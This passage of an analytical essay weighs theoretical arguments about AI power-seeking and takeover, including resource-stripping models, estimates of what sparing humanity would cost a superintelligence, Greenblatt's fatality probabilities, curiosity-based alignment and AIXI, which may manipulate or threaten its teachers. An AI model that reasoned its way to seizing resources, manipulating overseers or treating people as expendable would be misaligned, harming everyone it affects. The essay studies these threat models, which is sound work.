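They also admit that dividing the universe into independent regions is unrealistic, since physics has no such boundaries. Without the boundaries, people might be safer or in more danger. An agent whose factories depended on a healthy neighbouring society would have a reason to look after it, though the model can express that reason only as a supply of resources. But waste heat from the factories could make the neighbouring land uninhabitable even if the agent took nothing from it.

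Valuing each region separately and adding up the results rules out some values. For example, an agent that does this can't value the factory region more highly when people are alive to use what the factory makes.

For human welfare, the model's most serious simplification is that the agent's objective depends only on the final state. A thousand years of misery make no difference to the objective if the region is back in good condition when the agent takes its last action. For the same reason, the agent will wait any length of time for an investment to produce benefits. If the objective added up people's condition at every step, the misery would count, and a slow investment would have less time to make up for that misery.

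Finally, the model assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, however many strategies there are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that "in any realistic environment, literal maximization of expected utility is intractable", and that we may therefore learn little from their results about what a particular limited system would find.

Much of the argument still holds despite this concession, because the proofs show that for every strategy that takes nothing from the region, a better one exists that takes something. An agent that can't find the best strategy may still find that better one, and in the Bit Universe it is easy to find. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region, a sufficiently powerful system that approximates one very probably would too, provided it could work out how.

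An agent that accepts any good-enough outcome, like Simon's satisficer, may not need to examine the region humans occupy. With w = 0, an agent satisfied with two 1s can get them from the factory region, while one that requires three needs energy from the people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a modest target makes an agent safe, because the agent could also reach the target by building a powerful maximiser.

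### What the critics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proofs but thinks they establish little about AI. Theorems 1 and 2 concern agents that don't care about people at all, and such agents would unsurprisingly treat people badly. Thorstad compares their attitude to people with his own attitude to coffee beans, which he grinds every morning.

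Thorstad points out that the designers would presumably choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and could easily give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources from other regions to people, as it does in the example when w is above 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect people to be dissatisfied anyway, because human preferences are complicated and the agent pushes every region to an extreme. Thorstad replies that this claim about preferences may be important but doesn't follow from the theorems.

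He is right, since the model takes Uᵢ as given and doesn't describe how designers would arrive at it. But a larger weight is only a partial answer, because it makes the agent try harder to produce 1s in the human region, which benefits people only if 1s are what they need.

Thorstad also suggests simple repairs, such as having the agent multiply an action's value by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the action not to be catastrophic. With w = 0, burning the whole human region is worth 4. If the agent puts that probability at 1%, the value falls to 0.04, below the 2 it can get by leaving people alone. This repair depends on accurate estimates, and an agent that searches through many plans for the highest score will tend to pick ones whose probability it has overestimated.

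Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claims that power or resources may help with many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue them, and that agents may pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the third claim, and Thorstad finds no adequate argument for it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

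Theorem 2 shows that an indifferent agent in the model will pursue useful resources, but it guarantees only one non-null action, which might be a small purchase. The conclusion of total ruin comes from the rules of the Bit Universe. The model can represent Thorstad's concern for other people's welfare as a large D. It is less able to represent his respect for the law, because a rule against robbery concerns what an agent does, while the model assigns value only to outcomes.

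Thorstad thinks capable systems are likely to have such scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its reply is some evidence that such a system won't treat an instruction as a bare objective, but it is only an answer in a conversation.

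Other critics ask what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality biases it only in certain ways, including towards leaving less to chance and preserving its present desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on specific rules about regions and resources, so their theorems give limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

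Tarsney replaces those rules with a general definition of power. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about everything it could in the other, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked this way, because neither offers everything the other does. If the agent in the Bit Universe has burned the human region, it can still fill the factory region with 1s, but it can never have 1011 in the human region again. If it has committed itself to sparing the people, it can still have 1011 in the human region, but it can never fill the factory region with 1s. The choice between these positions depends on what the agent values, which in the example is w.

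The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it.

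## The cost and the possible benefit of leaving humanity alive

Suppose an agent is so powerful that nobody can stop it from doing what it likes with the Earth. Whether people survive then depends on whether their survival is worth more to the agent than what it gives up by sparing them. Several AI safety researchers have tried to estimate what the agent would give up, and their estimates agree fairly well. They disagree much more about what human survival would be worth to it.

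### What sparing people would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) repeats the argument he made with Benson-Tilsen that an indifferent AI could take energy from both the Earth and space, so the much larger supply in space is no reason for it to ignore the Earth. If the AI enclosed the sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all its light, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die. The biosphere would add only a little energy, but the AI could burn it early on to build space probes faster. Probes that leave sooner can reach more galaxies, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands.

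Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should have said how much the AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible and thinks most of the AI's loss from sparing people would come from delay, because an AI that builds up industry as fast as it can will wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to slow down, by closer to a month than a year.

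Greenblatt (2025) gives similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects that keeping people alive, though perhaps only in shelters while the oceans boil, would delay the AIs by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would use more, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping people only as software (uploads) might use about a trillionth.

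Anyone can check these fractions against astronomy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth now could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. He also gives the loss as three galaxies a year, which differs from the four a year that these figures imply because of rounding.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
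|---|---|---|
| 2 days | About 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 15 |

Christiano's range therefore covers delays from two days to five years, and his one-month delay is well within it. Greenblatt's one-year delay is also well below a billionth. Greenblatt's figure for uploads looks optimistic, since it leaves only two days to scan everyone, and he later wrote that rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as rounding them up for shelters.

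Once the AI has spread through space, looking after people takes almost none of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving them a whole star would use far less than one part in 10²⁰ of those resources. He is right, since with 100 billion stars in each of 20 billion galaxies, one star is about one part in 2 × 10²¹ of the total.

Ord's figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, though he admits this isn't settled. If that assumption is wrong, galaxies might never move out of reach, and an optimiser would probably lose even less by waiting.

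The loss is this small only for a patient agent. The optimiser on the planet cares only about the next thousand years, so it loses one part in 12,000 by waiting a month, and more if its output is still growing when the thousand years end. Greenblatt doesn't expect a slight concern for people to restrain an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million by waiting a month.

An AI would also lose more by leaving humanity alive if it had competitors. If several AIs are racing for the same galaxies, a month's delay barely changes the total available, but an AI that waits could lose most of its share to the others. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for people to die once AIs are in charge.

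### A share of the universe or a price in galaxies

If a patient agent loses so little by sparing people, even a very slight concern for them might seem enough reason to do so. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than this on many minor aims, such as treating fictional characters well.

In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one critic called this a fallacy. A month's delay would lose a tiny share of the universe, but that share is a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. The critic imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it towards apples.

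Both sides can be right, because they have different objectives in mind. Let G be the number of galaxies the agent reaches, and let w be the amount it adds to its score if people survive. The critic's agent has an objective that is linear in resources, so every galaxy is worth as much as the last:

U = G + w

This agent loses 0.25 by waiting a month, so it waits only if w is more than 0.25. If w is 0.01, it values humanity as much as a billion stars, but it would still let everyone die rather than wait.

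Another agent might have diminishing returns, so that each extra galaxy adds less than the one before:

U = ln G + w

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of galaxies adds about 0.69 to the score, whether the agent goes from 10 to 20 or from 10 billion to 20 billion. Losing a quarter of a galaxy out of 20 billion lowers the score by 0.25 divided by 20 billion, or about 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹. A weight of w = 10⁻¹⁰ is eight times what is needed to make this agent wait.

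The difference is easier to see if we imagine a universe with only 20 galaxies in reach and the same proportional loss each month:

| Objective | Galaxies in reach | w | Loss from waiting a month | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | No |
| Linear | 20 | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| Logarithmic | 20 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| Logarithmic | 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |

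A larger universe makes people less safe from the linear agent, because it loses more from a month's delay when there are more galaxies, while w stays the same. This is the opposite of the hope that Soares was answering. The logarithmic agent cares only about the share it loses, so the size of the universe makes no difference.

Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns. He uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to devote a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources to something, however large the total. He would call the taste for apples a slight preference instead. He accepts that an AI which cares only about how matter is arranged, and has no other scruples, wouldn't spare people, since it would have no reason to favour matter that is already human. But he thinks motives can take other forms, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone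 on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

That is true of people, but it doesn't show which kind of caring an AI would have. One critic thought Greenblatt's version described humans well, as well as minds whose parts bargain like members of a parliament. But he or she thought it fit poorly with AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful behaviour. Another critic thought a superintelligence would lose many of its general abilities if it were so insensitive to absolute amounts. Greenblatt replied that it wasn't obvious to him that advanced minds would care roughly linearly about how matter is arranged across the cosmos.

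The case of the optimiser on the planet, which maximises computation, supports the critics in this dispute. One of them estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second. A person who needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort uses about 8,000 kilograms, which could otherwise perform nearly 10³⁹ operations a second. The matter needed for 8 billion people is only about one part in 100 billion of the Earth's mass, but an agent that measures the loss by the number of operations will consider it enormous.

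Small preferences can also conflict. An AI that would give up a few resources to preserve people might give up slightly more to make the Earth as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible, by standards that exclude them. Greenblatt answers that it could satisfy both preferences by moving people to shelters first. This works only if the competing preference is about the planet rather than the people.

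Both formulas reward survival regardless of welfare, so an agent could collect w by keeping people alive but wretched. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI set aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

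Greenblatt means a more ordinary kind of concern, in which the AI respects what existing people want. He asks whether humans who found aliens living on a planet would do anything as bad as killing them if the aliens wanted to stay there and not be replaced by computers. An AI with this attitude would need to understand that people object to being killed or altered, but it wouldn't need to measure their welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this attitude would be hard to achieve, because the AI's other preferences would distort it. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still alter them, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites.

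### The sunlight that falls on the Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky used a comparison to money to argue that absolute amounts matter even when they are a tiny share of the total. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that share of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford to. His fortune would cover only about 2 billion such gifts, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

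Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would save people either. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. People could keep the Earth's sunlight through trade only if they used it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it.

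Several people who discussed the essay online objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million and concluded that anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would be right. Another thought the stranger was the wrong comparison, because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. Supporters of the essay answered that rich people give to the causes they care about, and that no one can count on being one of those causes.

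Another contributor distinguished caring a little about people from caring enough to keep them alive. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but once it starts taking the planet apart, air, food and a safe place to live will no longer be free, and they will cost more than a dollar.

Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than some of his critics assumed. He was answering people who say AIs will leave humanity alone simply because the solar system is large. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted. If an AI wanted people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

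He is right on this narrow point, and it holds for both of the objectives above. If w = 0, any loss is too much. But his figure is a share of one star's light. An AI that will eventually have 10²¹ stars would lose far less from a permanent hole in one Dyson sphere than from a month's delay, so the sunlight is a poor guide to how much it would have to care about humans to leave them alive.

In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky grants that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them, but he thinks a tiny amount is as hard to achieve as complete devotion. He compares it to writing an operating system that behaves like Windows 11 only occasionally, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. The comparison works if caring about people requires a full account of what is good for them. It is less convincing if the AI needs only a reluctance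 to kill, which training could produce without anyone specifying it.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt estimates how likely people are to survive if AIs that nobody intended to put in charge have all the power. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and the numbers are his own judgements, but he shows how he combines them.

He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. It might care about them, or others, such as aliens it meets later, might offer it something to spare them. He includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will return the favour. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against others or fails to act on its motive. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or roughly 70%.

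There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares enough about people to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on them. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. A few AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Two other causes add to the risk of extinction. He gives a 4% chance that everyone dies because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he gives a further 5% chance that the AI kills everyone to gain or keep power. Together with the risk from expansion, these add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26% of all people to the average and brings it to around half. Christiano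 also thinks the chance of billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%.

Under questioning, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs themselves care enough about people to spend one part in 10 billion of their resources on them at 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them a reason to at 75%, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to his original figure. But he agrees that they aren't independent, because if caring about weaker beings is rare, both AIs and their potential trading partners are less likely to do it. He also put the chance that rapid expansion kills most people at about 35%, higher than his earlier estimate.

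His estimate therefore depends more on trade than on kindness, and trade is the part with the least evidence. One critic thought trade was much less likely than not to save people from something like death, and that the AI's own kindness had at most about a 25% chance of doing so.

### Priorities too small to act on

One reason Greenblatt gives for why a small motive might fail is that an agent's capacity may be limited. An AI might want people to live, know that it does, and never get round to acting on it. He says people and organisations hardly ever do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. A building firm might gladly pay a dollar to save a rare beetle, but it would first have to send someone to look for beetles.

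Simon's satisficer has the same weakness, because it takes the first plan that is good enough and may never reach the plan that includes shelters. Even a very fast agent that spent only one second on each of a billion priorities this small would need 32 years to consider them in turn, and it would lose about 95 galaxies in that time. It could avoid this by considering many priorities at once. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better able than people to deal with tiny priorities, and he rates this kind of neglect as plausible but unlikely.

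A commenter on the notes described a related problem for agents that don't always choose the option they prefer. Suppose preserving the Earth is an agent's second choice, which it picks one time in ten. The Earth survives one time in ten if preserving it takes a single decision, but only one time in a million if it takes six separate decisions, each of which can undo the others. So an AI that sometimes says it would save the Earth may almost never carry out a long plan to do so.

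### Whether a curious AI would keep people

Elon Musk thinks an AI could want to keep humanity alive without particularly caring about people. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its systems "maximally curious". He expected such an AI to favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as the Earth is more interesting than Mars.

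Musk made the argument at greater length in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain minuscule numbers of extra identical robots or solar cells, but would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop. Patel objected that people are more interesting than rocks, but perhaps not more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI trying to understand the universe would want many types of consciousness, not just a large amount of one.

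Musk told Patel that humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that the good outcome is a matter of probability. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't. By July 2026 his advice was to "enjoy the ride" (*Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, The News International, 2026).

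His point about identical robots is good. A second copy of a robot teaches the AI almost nothing new, so curiosity has diminishing returns. To that extent, a curious AI is more like the logarithmic agent than the linear one, and may think a month's delay worth accepting to have a whole civilisation to study. But the AI could spend that month's resources on something other than identical robots, and a quarter of a galaxy could hold many things it hasn't seen before.

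The blogger Scott Alexander responded to Musk's original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. He suggested that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in people who are flourishing. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

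Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and run simulations instead. These might be crude and need little computing power, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. And if the AI judges how interesting something is by its complexity, it may prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex.

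### Two measures of curiosity

How far these objections apply depends on what the AI's curiosity actually rewards. Researchers who build agents that explore for themselves often use one of two measures. The first is prediction error, which rewards the agent for seeing things it didn't expect:

reward = −log₂ P(o)

P(o) is the probability the agent assigned to an observation o before making it. The agent earns 0 bits for an observation it was certain of, 1 bit for one with a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits for one with a probability of 1/8.

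The second measure is information gain, which rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain about how something works:

reward = H(before) − H(after)

H is the agent's uncertainty about which explanation is right, also in bits. It is 1 when two explanations are equally likely and 0 when the agent is sure of one. If explanation i has probability pᵢ, then H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose the agent can watch a bare plain that never changes, a fair coin that someone tosses once a day, or a town council that votes yes or no once a day. The agent knows that the coin is fair. It also knows that the council has a habit of voting one way 90% of the time, but it doesn't know which way. The average rewards per day are:

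| What the agent watches | Prediction error, first day | Prediction error, after years | Information gain, first day | Information gain, after years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Town council | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Almost 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The council at first scores higher than the plain on both measures, as Musk would expect. But an agent that seeks prediction errors will end up watching the coin, because the coin stays just as unpredictable after the council has become fairly easy to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, since such an agent may stop exploring a maze to watch a screen full of static. Alexander's objection about noise is therefore correct for this measure.

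Information gain avoids the problem, because the agent learns nothing about a fair coin's next toss from the last one. But as the agent learns, it has less and less reason to keep watching. The second vote gives it 0.21 bits on average and the third 0.12, and its total expected gain can't exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with, however long it watches.

Musk could reply that people keep changing. If a new council with unknown habits takes office every 20 years, the agent can gain another bit of information each time. But it would learn faster if it replaced the council every week, or replaced the voters with another species. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of human flourishing, lizard people might seem more interesting.

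An agent may also learn more by experimenting on people than by watching them. If it only watches a well-fed council, it will never find out whether hunger changes how people vote. If it thinks yes and no are equally likely, it can gain up to 1 bit of information by starving half the council. Neither measure has a term for welfare, so the agent counts no loss when the councillors suffer.

A third version of curiosity would be even worse. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, its surest way to achieve this is to empty the solar system. It is rewarded for being certain, unlike the agent that seeks information gain, which is rewarded for learning.

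During training, all these systems might explore jungles and send probes to the moons of Neptune, so their developers could easily mistake one kind of curiosity for another. Alexander thinks this is a problem for any goal a company tries to give an AI by rewarding its behaviour.

### Keeping people in case they prove useful

An agent that has no use for people now may discover one later. If it turns out not to need them, it can still get rid of them then, but it may be unable to get them back once it has destroyed them. Recreating a civilisation would mean recovering its languages, institutions and history as well as its people. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

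One contributor to the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay compares humanity to an inherited art object that costs a dollar a year to store and has a small chance of one day selling for much more. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter asking a future AI not to use its power to replace humanity, also appeals to the AI's own interests.

An agent that places no terminal value on people can still have reason to keep them alive for their option value. Suppose the linear agent has w = 0 but thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity will prove as useful to it as 100 galaxies. Keeping humanity alive is then worth 1 galaxy on average and requires giving up 0.25, so the agent does it. If the chance is only 0.2%, the average falls to 0.2 galaxies, which is less than the agent would give up, so it doesn't keep humanity alive.

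But the agent may not need everyone. Suppose it scans a few thousand people, copies the world's libraries, and takes two days over it. With a 1% chance of needing humanity, and a sample that preserves 90% of its usefulness, the choice looks like this:

| What the agent keeps | Expected usefulness | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sample | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
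| Everyone | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The sample is the better option unless it loses more than 23% of humanity's usefulness. How much it loses depends on what the agent might want people for. A few thousand scans would probably preserve most of what there is to know about human biology, but they would preserve much less of what a civilisation of billions would have gone on to do, which is what Musk thinks a curious AI would want to see.

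If the agent hopes to sell people, the buyer's wishes matter. One of Greenblatt's critics argued that stored copies would appeal to the widest range of buyers, because the AI could rebuild the solar system for them later. On this view, the AI would lose only those buyers who insisted on the undisturbed original. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider nearly as bad as death, and he expects buyers who care about humans to care about what humans want.

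For the people concerned, a stored copy that nobody ever runs is no better than death, and Greenblatt counts it as death in his estimates. He expects an AI to run copies, because running a few takes so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. But an AI that keeps the copies only for possible later use has no motive to run them until a buyer arrives or it has a question they can answer.

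## AIXI and the cost of exact evaluation

An agent that keeps people in case they prove useful needs to know how likely they are to do so. In the examples so far, that probability was given. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent, AIXI, that would work out such probabilities for itself by considering every environment a computer program could simulate. No machine can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an upper limit on what an agent could work out from its experience.

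### An agent that considers every computable environment

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Its objective is the total reward it receives by the end of its life in cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts its rule for choosing an action on one line, which is easier to read in two parts:

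aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Each program q stands for a possible environment. U is a general-purpose computer that runs q on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI initially gives more weight to simpler environments. W is the total weight of all the programs that print a particular sequence, so a program that gets any past observation or reward wrong is excluded. In the rest of the formula, the agent plans ahead by assuming that it will take the best action in every later cycle (max) and averaging over what it might observe in between (Σ).

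Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 if an outbreak of fever ends, and three programs fit everything it has seen:

| Program | Length | Relative weight | If the agent sends doctors | If it imposes quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 4 | Outbreak ends | Outbreak continues |
| B | 11 bits | 2 | Outbreak continues | Outbreak ends |
| C | 12 bits | 1 | Outbreak continues | Outbreak ends |

Sending doctors has a 4 in 7 chance of ending the outbreak and quarantine has a 3 in 7 chance, so AIXI sends doctors. If the outbreak continues, AIXI discards program A, whose prediction was wrong, and tries quarantine next.

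People's welfare matters to AIXI only as far as it affects its reward. Hutter says AIXI may manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI so that its utility can depend on its whole history, the record of everything it has done and observed. A designer could then give it an objective other than reward, but the record can still contain only reports of suffering, not the suffering itself.

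Such an agent also needs a value for histories that end early, because some programs stop printing observations. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 per cycle, while a risky one has an even chance of paying 2 or ending everything. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, and the value after the end is zero, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. This ranking depends on the rewards being positive. If the rewards measured people's suffering and were all negative, an early end would be the agent's best outcome.

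The weights also depend on U, since a program that is short for one computer may be long for another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" set of weights that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never get another reward if it departs from a particular policy. If that policy is to send doctors every time, AIXI may never try quarantine and so never learn that it works better.

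AIXI's definition also places it outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in the world can overwrite its policy, which is a poor assumption for an agent that people might switch off. AIXI also can't consider a world containing another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and AIXI isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their world and reason about one another. This removes an unrealistic assumption, but it doesn't remove the computation needed to consider so many possibilities.

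### Why no machine can run AIXI

To calculate W, a machine would have to determine which programs will eventually print the right sequence and which will run forever without doing so. No general procedure can determine this. The machine could run all the programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it printed the right sequence. Its estimate would rise towards the true value, but the machine could never determine how much was missing. Hutter (2003) concluded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that approximations to AIXI's action eventually settle on the right one, though extremely slowly, and that we can never be sure they have done so.

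Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even this was too optimistic. With an unlimited future and the usual definition of value, no procedure's answers are guaranteed to settle on AIXI's action. One difficulty is that if doctors and quarantine have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate approximations may keep switching between them. If value is defined differently and the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, there is a procedure whose answers do settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

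Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches every string of P bits for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. In each cycle, it runs the programs that have such a proof and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

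The preparation takes time on the order of P² × 2^P, and each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l. A program length limit of 100 bits allows programs about as long as a 12-letter word. If each program ran for a second, a single decision could take 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years. The preparation would take even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

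Approximations that consider fewer environments can work on a small scale. Hutter describes one that samples possible futures instead of going through them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can also be seen as approximating how AIXI predicts. But they admit that the theory has not been the main source of modern AI, and that no one has derived a practical large-scale method from it.

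### When the average doesn't exist

Even with unlimited computation, an agent can't calculate an expected utility that has no definite value. Standard AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards are bounded, but an objective such as the total welfare of everyone who will ever live has no obvious upper limit.

Suppose one hypothesis has probability 1/2 and utility 2, the next has probability 1/4 and utility 4, then 1/8 and 8, and so on. Each adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. The total would stay finite if the probabilities fell fast enough to offset the rising utilities. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that they can't if the utility function is computable and unbounded, every computable environment that fits the evidence has a positive probability, and those probabilities don't fall faster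 than every computable function.

The proof uses B(j), the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. No computable function can stay above B indefinitely, because one of the first j programs could then use that function to print a number larger than B(j), which is a contradiction. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment that is consistent with everything the agent has seen and gives at least as much utility as the number printed. The environment's probability has a computable lower bound, so B(j) exceeds 1 divided by that probability infinitely often. The expected utility sum therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and can't converge.

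The number 10^(10^100) takes only a few symbols to write. Suppose a strange hypothesis implies that sending doctors will lead to that many happy people, and the hypothesis takes 500 more bits to describe than an ordinary one. Its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, but it still contributes far more to expected welfare than everyone now alive. An equally strange hypothesis may imply that quarantine is better, so the choice between two responses to a fever would depend on which of these hypotheses had slightly more weight.

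de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. The agent can't use it to choose between policies.

The simplest remedy, according to de Blanc, is a bounded utility function. Diminishing returns aren't enough, since even the logarithm of the number of galaxies grows without limit. One bounded function of the number of happy people, N, is N / (N + 10 billion). It gives 0.44 for 8 billion people and 0.9988 for 8 trillion. But doubling the 8 trillion adds only about 0.0006, and many people would object to an agent that cared so little about trillions of extra lives.

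Another remedy is to consider fewer environments. An agent that was certain it could never reach more than 20 billion galaxies could calculate an upper bound on how many people there might ever be. AIXI can't be certain of this, because it never gives zero probability to a computable world that fits what it has seen.

### Thirty acts and a billion combinations

Now suppose the agent has an oracle that instantly gives the value of any choice's result. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, shows that choosing can still take too long. His introductory example is a salad bar. If you can rate each ingredient by itself, you only need to look at each one once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste delicious alone and terrible together. When ingredients interact like this, you have to consider every combination to be sure of making the best salad, and n ingredients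 make 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

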